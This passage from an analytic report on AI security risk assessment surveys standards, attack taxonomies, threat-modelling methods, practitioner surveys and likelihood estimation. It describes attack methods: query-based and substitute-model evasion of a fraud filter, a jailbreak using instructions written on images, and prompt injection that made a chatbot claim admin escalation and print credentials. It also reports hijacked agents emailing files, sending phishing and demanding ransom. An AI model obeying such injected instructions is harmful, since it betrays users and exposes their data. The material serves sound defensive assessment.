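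IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on a specialist website about the 27000 series, outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI, Clause 6 the types of compromise, and Clause 7 mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. Annex A maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

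The standard covers at least a dozen attacks, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. It also covers model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour, and output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack into another system. About a page on each attack describes it, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it.

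Annex A is probably the most useful part of the standard for a risk assessor. A team that has added training data to its inventory can look up which attacks apply to that data and at what stage they occur. A page is enough to recognise a threat and write a credible scenario, but a tester would need more detail and can turn to the standard's extensive list of references.

IsecT's main criticism is that the standard deals with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards accidents and insiders. The standard gives little attention to design flaws, bugs and power problems, or to the people who develop and use the system. An employee who labels training data may be able to poison it more easily than any outsider could. A fraud filter can start missing fraud because customers' habits have changed, and an agent can delete the wrong files without anyone attacking it.

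This gap matters less for an organisation that already runs an ISMS. ISO/IEC 27005 covers human error and natural events, and a security team will normally have controls on staff access, so the organisation can add ISO/IEC 27090 to its existing threat list. The gap is more serious for an AI team that uses ISO/IEC 27090 as its only threat list. The draft standard prEN 18282 would not fill the whole gap either. CEN-CENELEC includes model flaws among the problems to address, but defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", which does not obviously cover an employee with access to the labels.

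IsecT also notes that the standard concentrates on threats that concern the system's owner. It therefore mostly excludes misuse of an AI system against other people, such as a fraudster using a speech service to imitate someone's grandson.

### Catalogues of attacks and a method for using them

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, covers much of the same material as ISO/IEC 27090. The taxonomy's four dimensions, described earlier, suit a team deciding what kind of attacker to test against, while the asset mapping in ISO/IEC 27090 suits a team working through an inventory.

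The 2025 edition introduced an index for referring precisely to individual attacks and mitigations. According to Vassilev, it should also help companies build products that check compliance. Risk assessors can use its identifiers immediately. If the security team writes "data manipulation" in its register and the AI team writes "poisoning" in another, a shared identifier shows that they mean the same attack. NIST intends to update the taxonomy every year, so each register should also record the edition.

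MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. It helps an assessor turn a general threat, such as model theft, into a sequence of actions that a tester can try. But as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) point out in *STRIDE-AI*, it does not show how to carry out the assessment. They make a similar complaint about a list of ten vulnerabilities in language model applications, published by the software security foundation OWASP.

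In May 2026, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz proposed a method that adapts STRIDE, a checklist that software designers use to find threats. STRIDE is named after the initials of six kinds of threat, and they give each an AI counterpart.

| STRIDE | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a popular model and records what users type |
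| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a trigger in the training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace the cause of a harmful output |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs use as much energy and time as possible |
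| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets a model to break its safety rules |

The full assessment has six phases: defining the scope, discovering assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, penetration testing and reporting. A web tool guides the assessor through them and keeps each phase locked until the earlier ones are complete.

Threat modelling takes four steps. First, the assessor maps how data flows from its source to the model's output and marks the boundaries where the system passes from trusted to untrusted material. Second, the assessor goes through the six rows of the table at each boundary. Third, the assessor draws an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. Finally, the assessor chooses mitigations according to a risk score, which is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is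 critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low.

This gives assessors an order in which to work, which the catalogues lack, and security teams that already use STRIDE will find the method easy to learn. But the table has no row for evasion. Alignment bypass comes closest, but it concerns the safety rules of a language model. A bank could work through all six rows for its fraud filter without recording the threat of a fraudster who shapes payments to pass it. The table also omits model extraction, although the paper lists it elsewhere as a threat to the model layer. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the method is currently optimised for language models.

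The researchers evaluated it on one sandboxed chatbot, which used the Llama-3-8b model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. They prepared 50 adversarial prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot left its permitted scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses and settled disagreements by consensus.

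Before any mitigation, 80% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around them so that the model would treat them as material to read. The success rate fell to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which reduced the risk score from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

The category results include 85%, 75% and 15%, but each category had 30 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives any of these percentages. The paper does not explain this. The reduction in likelihood is also hard to follow, because the scale depends on the expertise and tools an attack requires, and the mitigations did not make those tools harder to obtain.

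In one attack, the researchers spread instructions across fragments of a complaint email. The chatbot replied that it had made the customer an administrator, and printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. But the description of the setup does not mention a user database, so the chatbot may have invented the list. An assessor would have to find out whether the list was real, because only a real list would expose an asset.

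The evaluation shows that two mitigations helped one chatbot, but not that STRIDE-AI finds threats a team would otherwise miss. Testing that would have required other teams to assess the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE or one of the catalogues. The researchers plan a study with several assessors, but mainly to standardise the scoring.

### Weaknesses without a location

A conventional software flaw usually has a specific location in the code. Suppose a researcher finds that version 2.3 of a program crashes on a long file name. The maker corrects the code, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A scanner can then check the software versions on a company's machines against the catalogue and list the machines that need the patch. The company can record the specific flaw in its risk register and close the entry once the patch is in place.

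The flaw in a fraud filter that lets a carefully shaped payment through is much harder to locate. The filter's answer depends on its weights as a whole, and the code that runs it may be free of errors. Karagjaur describes the vulnerability behind evasion as the existence of inputs that closely resemble correctly classified ones but get a completely wrong answer. This description is fair, but the filter's owner cannot learn from it which inputs those are or what to repair.

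*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, researchers, lawyers and officials, attributes the difference to how these weaknesses arise. A model's weaknesses come from a complex interaction between its training data and its training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict them before training is complete. Developers also cannot test every input afterwards. A loan form with 30 fields and ten possible answers in each has 10³⁰ possible inputs, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to test at a million per second.

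Patching is also harder because the owner may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its ordinary work. If the bank retrains its filter to catch the payment that got through, the filter may start blocking similar purchases by honest customers, while the fraudster looks for another gap. Sometimes no patch is feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expect organisations to leave models with known vulnerabilities in service more often than they would other software, and to reduce the risk by other means. The bank could, for example, have a person review large payments.

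The standard definition of a vulnerability can still apply to models. ISO/IEC 27005 requires only a weakness that someone can exploit. Musser and colleagues use a definition from the CERT guide to vulnerability disclosure that covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow a violation of security policy, and a model's tendency to misclassify certain inputs is a behaviour. They also say that standard risk management can be used to analyse such weaknesses. The difficulty is mostly with routines such as scanning, repair deadlines and public disclosure, which security teams have built around flaws that have a specific location.

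Vassilev recommends scanning downloaded models before use, even though he calls model weights "meaningless to scan", because no one can tell from the numbers alone what the model can do or how it will behave. A scanner may still detect the hidden code that model files can carry. A clean result is some evidence that the file contains no such code, but a poisoned model with a secret trigger could get the same result. The security team should therefore record what the scan covered and not simply mark the model as safe.

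Scanning the training data has a similar limit. Software can flag records that look unlike the rest, but Vassilev points out that it cannot separate poisoned records from genuine ones when their distributions overlap. The scan would therefore miss false repayment records that resemble real ones.

Repair deadlines also need some adjustment. The financial-technology firm described earlier allows six or twelve months to fix its lower risks, but a model's susceptibility to evasion may last as long as the model does. A register entry for it could state the model version, the attack, the attacker's access, the result, the test date and the events that would make the result out of date, most obviously retraining. Musser and colleagues note that a vulnerability can be short-lived where an organisation continually updates a model with new data, and that copies adapted on different devices may not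 share the same weaknesses. A defence that works on one copy may therefore fail on another.

This also makes disclosure difficult. Someone who discovers that a certain payment fools the filter can report it to the maker, but the maker may block only that payment, leaving thousands of similar ones that still fool the filter. The report may also not apply to other users who have trained the filter on their own customers' data. A NIST identifier for evasion would not solve this, because it identifies a kind of attack, whereas a CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product.

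It may also be unclear whether the finding is a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer. But wearing sunglasses is normal, and the system's makers should expect it.

### Is evasion an attack on an asset?

The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defined an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation, and defined integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Overview* (2026) has replaced that edition, but both definitions still matter because CEN-CENELEC copied them into prEN 18282.

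Suppose a fraudster has an ordinary merchant account with a payment company. The company's filter classifies each payment as legitimate or fraudulent. The fraudster changes the amount, time and description of a fraudulent payment until the filter classifies it as legitimate. The fraudster submits every version through the interface that the company gives all its merchants.

The fraudster does not destroy, steal or alter the filter, since *f* is the same function before and after the evasion. The filter keeps working for everyone else, so it is not disabled in the usual sense. Repeated attempts may expose something about how the filter decides, but a fraudster who succeeds the first time learns very little. Access is authorised because the fraudster has an account. The remaining possibility is unauthorised use, which depends on what the company allows its merchants to do. The evasion fits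 the definition if the company's terms prohibit payments designed to mislead the filter, but the case is weaker if they say only that merchants may submit payments.

Whether evasion breaches integrity depends on the information in question. The weights are still accurate and complete. Karagjaur classifies evasion as a breach of the integrity of input data, but the payment company received exactly the data that the fraudster sent. The classification better fits another attack in the thesis, in which someone intercepts and changes an honest person's input on its way to the model. In the fraudster's case, the clearest inaccuracy is in the output, because the filter labelled a fraudulent payment as legitimate.

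If an inaccurate output is a breach of integrity, however, ordinary errors are breaches too. A filter that misclassifies 1% of 100,000 daily payments would have 1,000 breaches a day without any attacker. The company could count only errors that someone caused deliberately, but the definition of integrity does not include intent.

There are still good arguments for calling the fraudster's conduct an attack. The company values the filter for its decisions, and the fraudster has defeated one of them. Security teams readily call it an attack when someone phones a help desk's public number and talks an employee into revealing a password, even though the caller also uses a permitted channel and leaves the telephone system intact. Evasion is also usually a step towards something that clearly fits the definition, such as stealing the payment. And if a company's incident procedure applies only to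 attacks, excluding evasion could mean that nobody investigates it.

However, people adapt to automated systems all the time, and most mean no harm. A shop that rewords its newsletter to keep it out of spam folders is doing something similar to the fraudster. If the terms of use determine what counts as an attack, the same input could be an attack on one company and acceptable to another. Calling every induced error an attack may also draw attention to outsiders when the problem is a poor model that its makers should improve.

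CEN-CENELEC defines model evasion as an attack in which someone "is able to alter correct behaviour" on particular inputs. This works if the system's behaviour counts as an asset and a wrong answer counts as a change to it. But it fits awkwardly with the general definition of an attack, which includes failed attempts, because model evasion under this wording has to succeed. A fraudster whose payments are all rejected has carried out an attack but not a model evasion, so the choice of definition affects how a tester counts results.

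A risk assessor can avoid much of the argument by starting from the threat. ISO/IEC 27005 defines a threat without reference to permission, so a payment shaped to pass the filter is a threat if the company could lose money from it. The company should also list the correctness of the filter's decisions as an asset, with an owner, and state in its terms that merchants may not submit payments designed to mislead the filter. Most malicious evasions would then also fit the definition of an attack.

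This does not work for someone wearing sunglasses who walks past a facial recognition camera. That person has not agreed to any terms, and the camera's owner cannot tell from the image whether they are wearing the sunglasses because of the sun or to avoid being recognised.

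## What the attacker is assumed to know and to be able to do

A payment company that lists evasion as a threat to its fraud filter also has to decide how much to assume the fraudster knows about the filter. A fraudster with a stolen copy of the weights can work out which payment will pass without sending the company anything. One with only a merchant account has to submit payments and see which go through. Testers who imitate the first fraudster will usually report a higher attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) against the same filter than testers who imitate the second.

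Some researchers want tests to model the second fraudster, because attackers with full knowledge seem to be rare. Others prefer the first, who has full knowledge, because secrets can leak. Either way, a security team needs more precise assumptions than "white-box" and "black-box" provide.

### Grades of knowledge and access

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, uses "grey-box" for both an attacker who knows a model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) but not its weights, and one who has the whole model but not its training data. For evasion, an attacker with the whole model can do nearly everything a white-box attacker can, while one who knows only the architecture has to build a substitute model. "Black-box" is also a broad term. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK*, a study of mistakes in evaluating black-box attacks, that a realistic assessment should also count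 the time an attacker's own computer spends on the attack.

Weights matter because they let the attacker compute the gradient of the model's error. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker measures the error of the model *f* as *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*). The gradient of *L* with respect to *x* shows how fast the error grows when each input feature changes slightly. The attacker shifts the features in the directions that increase the error, computes the gradient again, and repeats until *f* gives the wrong label.

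An attacker who doesn't have the weights but can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient. Suppose a filter returns a fraud score for a payment with 30 numerical fields. The fraudster submits the payment once, then 30 more times with a small change to a different field each time. The 31 scores show which changes lower the score, and ten such rounds take 310 queries. If the filter only accepts or rejects, each answer reveals less. The fraudster could find the highest accepted amount between 0 and 1,024 euros in ten queries by halving the range each time, but that amount may change if another field changes.

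A substitute model may help a fraudster who cannot see the real filter's answers. The fraudster trains the substitute on similar payments, uses its gradients to alter a payment until the substitute misclassifies it, and submits that payment to the real filter. The attack transfers if the real filter makes the same mistake.

An attacker's ability to change a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Besides the capabilities described earlier, NIST lists control of labels and of the inputs a model receives after deployment. A backdoor, the kind of poisoning that relies on a trigger, normally requires the attacker both to plant the trigger during training and to present it later. A contractor who labels payment records could plant the trigger but would need a merchant account, or an accomplice with one, to profit from it.

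The table translates these grades into the people a security team already records.

| What the attacker has | What becomes possible | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Can submit inputs but sees no answer | Blind changes; inputs prepared on a substitute | Member of the public, such as a spammer |
| Sees labels, with few queries | Evasion by trial and error | Customer, or anyone with a free account |
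| Sees scores, with many queries | Estimated gradients, model extraction, membership inference | Customer who connects through a programming interface |
| Data similar to the training data | A good substitute model | Competitor, former employee |
| Architecture or base model | A closer substitute | Supplier; anyone, if the base model is public |
| The training data itself | A very close substitute; better-planned poisoning | Data team, data supplier |
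| Can plant records or labels | Poisoning | Labelling contractor; anyone, if the data comes from the open web |
| Weights | Exact gradients and a finished copy of the model | Insider, model supplier, thief |
| Can change the model or its code | A hidden trigger | Developer, supplier of a model or software library |

The last column is only a starting point. Customers are normally black-box attackers, but *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an exception. The anti-virus product Cylance contained a list used to recognise harmless files. Because the company sold the product to home users, anybody could take it apart, find the list and insert text from it into malicious files, which the product then passed as harmless. Conversely, most employees of a payment company have never seen the filter's weights. A register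 entry such as "merchant, sees accept or reject, 500 payments a day" is therefore more useful than "black-box" or "outsider".

### The case for testing against realistic attackers

The argument for realistic tests has five steps:

1. Testing takes money and skilled staff, so an organisation can test only some attacks.
2. It should spend most on the attacks that are most likely to happen.
3. Real attackers seldom have full knowledge of a model and seldom compute gradients.
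4. A white-box test measures resistance to an attacker who has full knowledge and uses it.
5. White-box tests therefore give a misleading picture of the risk and take money from more useful tests.

Raff and colleagues make the fullest case, although they mainly ask whether companies should build robust models, which resist attack better but are usually less accurate. They argue that anyone with full knowledge of a system probably has an easier way to do harm. An intruder who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. A malware writer can disguise a program with widely available packing tools without studying the detector.

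The researchers combine three types of attack with three levels of knowledge and rate how realistic each of the nine combinations is for an average company. They rate all three white-box combinations as "impractical" and only black-box and grey-box evasion as "realistic". These ratings are based on their own judgement. For example, they rate poisoning as unrealistic without full knowledge, but a labelling contractor could poison data without knowing anything about the model.

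Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If all errors count equally and training costs are ignored, the two models break even when *z* = *Ap*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

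The researchers acknowledge that errors caused by an attacker can cost far more than ordinary ones. If they cost ten times as much, the same calculation shows that a robust model is worthwhile as long as its accuracy is at least about 86%. Whether to use a robust model therefore depends heavily on the frequency and cost of attacks, and testing the model can't determine either.

The cost argument is also weaker for tests than for defences. According to Raff and colleagues, training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. A white-box test uses an existing model, and the company that trained it already has the weights. The first premise is still true, since skilled testers are scarce, but it doesn't by itself rule out a white-box test.

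### What practitioners report

Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from surveys carried out in 2022 and 2023. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning, recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Of these, 24 (17.3%) reported that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows.

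Only five of the 24 responses described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. They did not need the model's gradients because they controlled the labels.

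The figure of five in 139, or 3.6%, can't be treated as an attack rate, because the participants were volunteers and some may have missed attacks. Fewer than a third claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats the claim that attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, and cites an earlier study in which 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common types of attack. The figure could also be too high if the two vehicle cases were ordinary failures.

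In the second survey, conducted between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their projects. In 32.8% of cases outsiders could send queries and see the outputs, and in 25.1% they could access nothing. Another 25.1% of participants left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. These figures describe access and do not measure how often attacks occurred or would succeed.

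The researchers then compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the number that published attacks required.

| Queries allowed or required | Practitioners' systems | Black-box evasion papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
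| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, so the limits on 24.1% of systems, the total for the last three ranges, would allow it. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could reach as many as 44.4%. The research assumptions are generous to the attacker, as Grosse and colleagues conclude, but they still describe about a quarter of the systems in the survey.

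Poisoning research also assumed that attackers had more access than most practitioners reported. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, whereas only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data. However, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned models made by someone else, which gives an attacker the chance to tamper with the model before the company receives it.

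The survey is a limited guide to today's systems. It covered only outside access, so it missed what an insider or a thief could do, and its questionnaire grouped employees with clients, although security teams would normally separate them. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so the figures largely omit companies that rent a language model from a supplier, which is now a common arrangement.

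No survey of similar size from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced these two. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference.

### What attackers have been seen to do

The position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the realism argument. It argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial attacks a low priority.

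In a February 2023 conference talk on their paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training set. A closer look at 100 possibly adversarial pages showed that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching company logos.

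This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that made the detector uncertain. If a skilled attacker had produced a page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, it would not have been in the sample. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a victim who never notices an evasion can't report it. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

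In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack may have taken much more of the team's time, so counting queries alone can understate an attacker's effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

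The more recent *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from Microsoft's red team, whose members imitate attackers to find weaknesses. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that took both text and images usually refused a harmful request typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of instruction on a picture. However, professional testers can pick whatever method is quickest, and criminals may choose differently.

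*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't query such a detector or obtain its gradients, so the most practical attacks are simple changes to network traffic, made without seeing how the detector responds.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that the model is often a small part of what an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, the first of which blocked attacks on a large scale, including those based on repeated queries. Few events reached the deep learning layer at the bottom. A white-box test of that layer alone could show a success rate near 100% for an attack that the first layer would stop. Testing only the model can also miss attacks on the rest of the system. In one of the Microsoft operations, testers used prompt injection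 to discover a system's internal functions, then to generate a script that ran them, and took private user data.

### Why full knowledge still matters

The figures on access are based on the assumption that an attacker without the weights can't make much use of gradients. That assumption is weaker if the attacker has a substitute model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks prepared with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) calls the distinction "far less relevant" once the attacker has a substitute, which goes too far given such a large difference. But a fraudster can try more than once. If each of five payments had an independent one-in-three chance of passing, at least one would pass about 87% of the time. Payments prepared on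 the same substitute will tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still well above 33%.

This has happened outside the laboratory. The email security company Proofpoint included information from its spam filter in the emails it processed. Outsiders used this information to build a copy of the filter, then used the copy to prepare emails that evaded the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked. They may be right, but the attackers evaded the model without having its weights.

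Public weights make a substitute easier to build. If a company fine-tunes a published model, an attacker who guesses which model it used already has something close to the company's version. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that many image recognition systems start from networks trained on the same public collection of images, which makes some details of these systems easy to guess. An attacker who can guess the starting model falls between the 4.1% and the 34.6% in the 2023 survey.

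Secrecy can also fail suddenly. One facial recognition company exposed its training data and code to anyone through a badly configured web service. Raff and colleagues count this as a lapse in basic security and a robust model as only a second line of defence against it. But security teams routinely plan second lines of defence, such as encrypting laptops that are supposed to stay in a locked office. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but it has to retrain a model whose weights are stolen, and attacks prepared on the old version may still work on the new one.

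Weak tests have misled researchers into thinking that defences worked. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors the attacker would have used it to find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), researchers adapted their attacks to this problem and got round seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that later evaluations found most of the past decade's seemingly effective defences to be flawed, and warn that research on language models may repeat the pattern. If a black-box tester fails to break a model, the model may be resistant, or the tester may have lacked time, skill or queries.

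The effort an attack takes has probably changed most since the surveys. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that more capable AI helps malicious actors find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. They don't measure this for attacks on models, and several of them work for a company that sells security testing. But the winners of the 2021 contest relied on expertise and patience, and a capable AI system can supply some of both by writing variations, reading the answers and training a substitute. An attack that wasn't worth the effort in 2022 may therefore be worth it in 2026.

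Automation also reduces the work for attackers who don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of computing which changes to try. With automation, real attackers may keep guessing this way but make far more guesses, so a test that allows only 100 queries because a person would get bored after that is no longer realistic.

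### Assumptions a security team can defend

The realism argument is a good guide to which tests to run first. The more than 20 experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to agree, since they ranked specifications for red teaming matched to real adversaries second among the most cost-effective priorities. But the argument does not justify dropping white-box tests, which show how much the company depends on keeping the model secret. A realistic test estimates only how a likely attacker would fare today.

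A defensible assumption names a route of access and a fact that limits it. The invented entries below do this for the payment company.

| Attacker | Access | What limits it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest merchant | Submits payments, sees accept or reject | 500 payments a day per account; identity checks on new accounts | Black-box, on the whole payment system |
| Labelling contractor | Can change labels on 2% of training records | A second person checks a sample | Retrain the filter with altered labels |
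| Former engineer | Has a copy of the weights | Access logs; the company retrains the filter every quarter | White-box on the filter, then the best results on the whole system |

Each limit is checkable, and many will turn out weaker than they look. If a fraudster can open 20 merchant accounts, a limit of 500 payments a day becomes 10,000. The company should also record what would make an entry out of date, such as a change that shows merchants the fraud score or moves the filter onto their devices. A team that writes these entries during threat identification can reuse them for the testing clause of prEN 18282.

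A white-box test is the right choice when attackers can already get the weights because the model is public, runs on customers' devices or has leaked. It is also appropriate when attackers have the resources to obtain them. Raff and colleagues recommend particular attention to robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. A white-box test is also needed whenever somebody claims that a defence works, since NIST gives evaluating defences as a main reason for assuming full knowledge. The tester should then know about the defence and adapt the attack to it.

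Passing a white-box test does not show that a model can resist every weaker attacker. White-box tests of image classifiers often use the small per-pixel limit *ε* described earlier. The phishing attackers stretched and cropped logos, which can change many pixels by much more than that. Their pages only had to convince a hurried victim, so a detector could pass the white-box test and still miss them. The tester therefore has to base the permitted changes on what the attacker needs to achieve, whatever the attacker is assumed to know.

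A company that rents its model can't run a white-box test itself. It can ask the supplier for test results, along with the attacker's assumed knowledge, the permitted changes and the model version. If the supplier refuses, the company can test a similar public model and try the successful attacks on its own system, as an attacker with a substitute model would. If those attacks fail, the company still doesn't know whether its model would resist an attacker who has the weights, and the risk register should list that as untested.

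## Rating the likelihood of an attack on a model

Suppose the payment company tests its fraud filter by imitating a dishonest merchant, and 40% of the disguised payments get through. That figure measures how often the attack works once somebody tries it. The likelihood in the risk register also depends on how often somebody will try, so the security team would be wrong to enter 40%.

ISO/IEC 27005 allows organisations to rate likelihood and consequence in words or in numbers. With words, the team chooses a level on each scale, such as "likely" and "serious", and looks up the level of risk in a grid the organisation agreed in advance. With numbers, the likelihood is a frequency or a probability over some period, the consequence is often a sum of money, and the level of risk is usually their product. Many organisations combine the two approaches by rating likelihood and consequence from 1 to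 5 and multiplying the points. Because these points are only ranks, a likelihood of 4 need not mean twice as many incidents as a likelihood of 2, and a score of 20 is not necessarily twice the risk of a score of 10.

### Attempts, successes and losses

For an attack on a model, it helps to split the likelihood into two factors:

risk = *F* × *p* × *L*

Here *F* is the number of attempts per year, *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the average loss from a success. If the company expects 200 disguised payments a year, 40% of them pass, and each one that passes costs the company €500, the expected loss is €40,000 a year. With two attempts a year, the expected loss is €400, although the test result is the same.

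| Factor | Evidence that informs it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of attempts, *F* | The company's logs and fraud complaints, incident databases, surveys | Attempts that nobody noticed or reported |
| Probability of success, *p* | Red-team tests, competitions, published attacks | Whether real attackers have the same access, skill and patience |
| Loss, *L* | Past losses, contracts, fines, impact assessments | Harm to people that costs the organisation nothing |

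Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a common method for expressing cyber risk in money, combines how often losses occur with how large they are. Huwyler recommends this approach for AI. In the formula above, the frequency of losses is *F* × *p*, so a team that has only tested its model has evidence about *p* but still needs an estimate of *F*. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, for example, lowered a chatbot's likelihood rating because fewer of their test attacks succeeded, but they had no estimate of *F*.

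The team has to count attempts the same way when it estimates the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Suppose four fraudsters a year each submit 25 payments, and each payment has a 2% chance of passing. The company should expect two fraudulent payments to pass (100 × 0.02). Each fraudster has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company should expect about 1.6 successful fraudsters (4 × 0.4). It should use the number of payments if each one that passes causes a loss, and the number of fraudsters if the damage is done after one success, as when an attacker extracts a secret. Multiplying the 100 payments by the 40% chance for each fraudster would wrongly give 40 losses.

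The factors also affect each other. Fraudsters who succeed tend to come back, and those who fail may move on to another company or try harder. A team that reduces *p* should therefore look at *F* again after a few months.

### When the attacker can try again

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

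1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't make a successful attack unlikely if the attacker can retry freely.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect on an AI agent and published the results in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments such as an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task but came across a prompt injection containing instructions for a harmful one. The hijacking succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful task.

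CAISI's staff looked closely at five of these harmful tasks. Four required the agent to send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious script, send a stranger a two-factor authentication code, and send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The fifth required it to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

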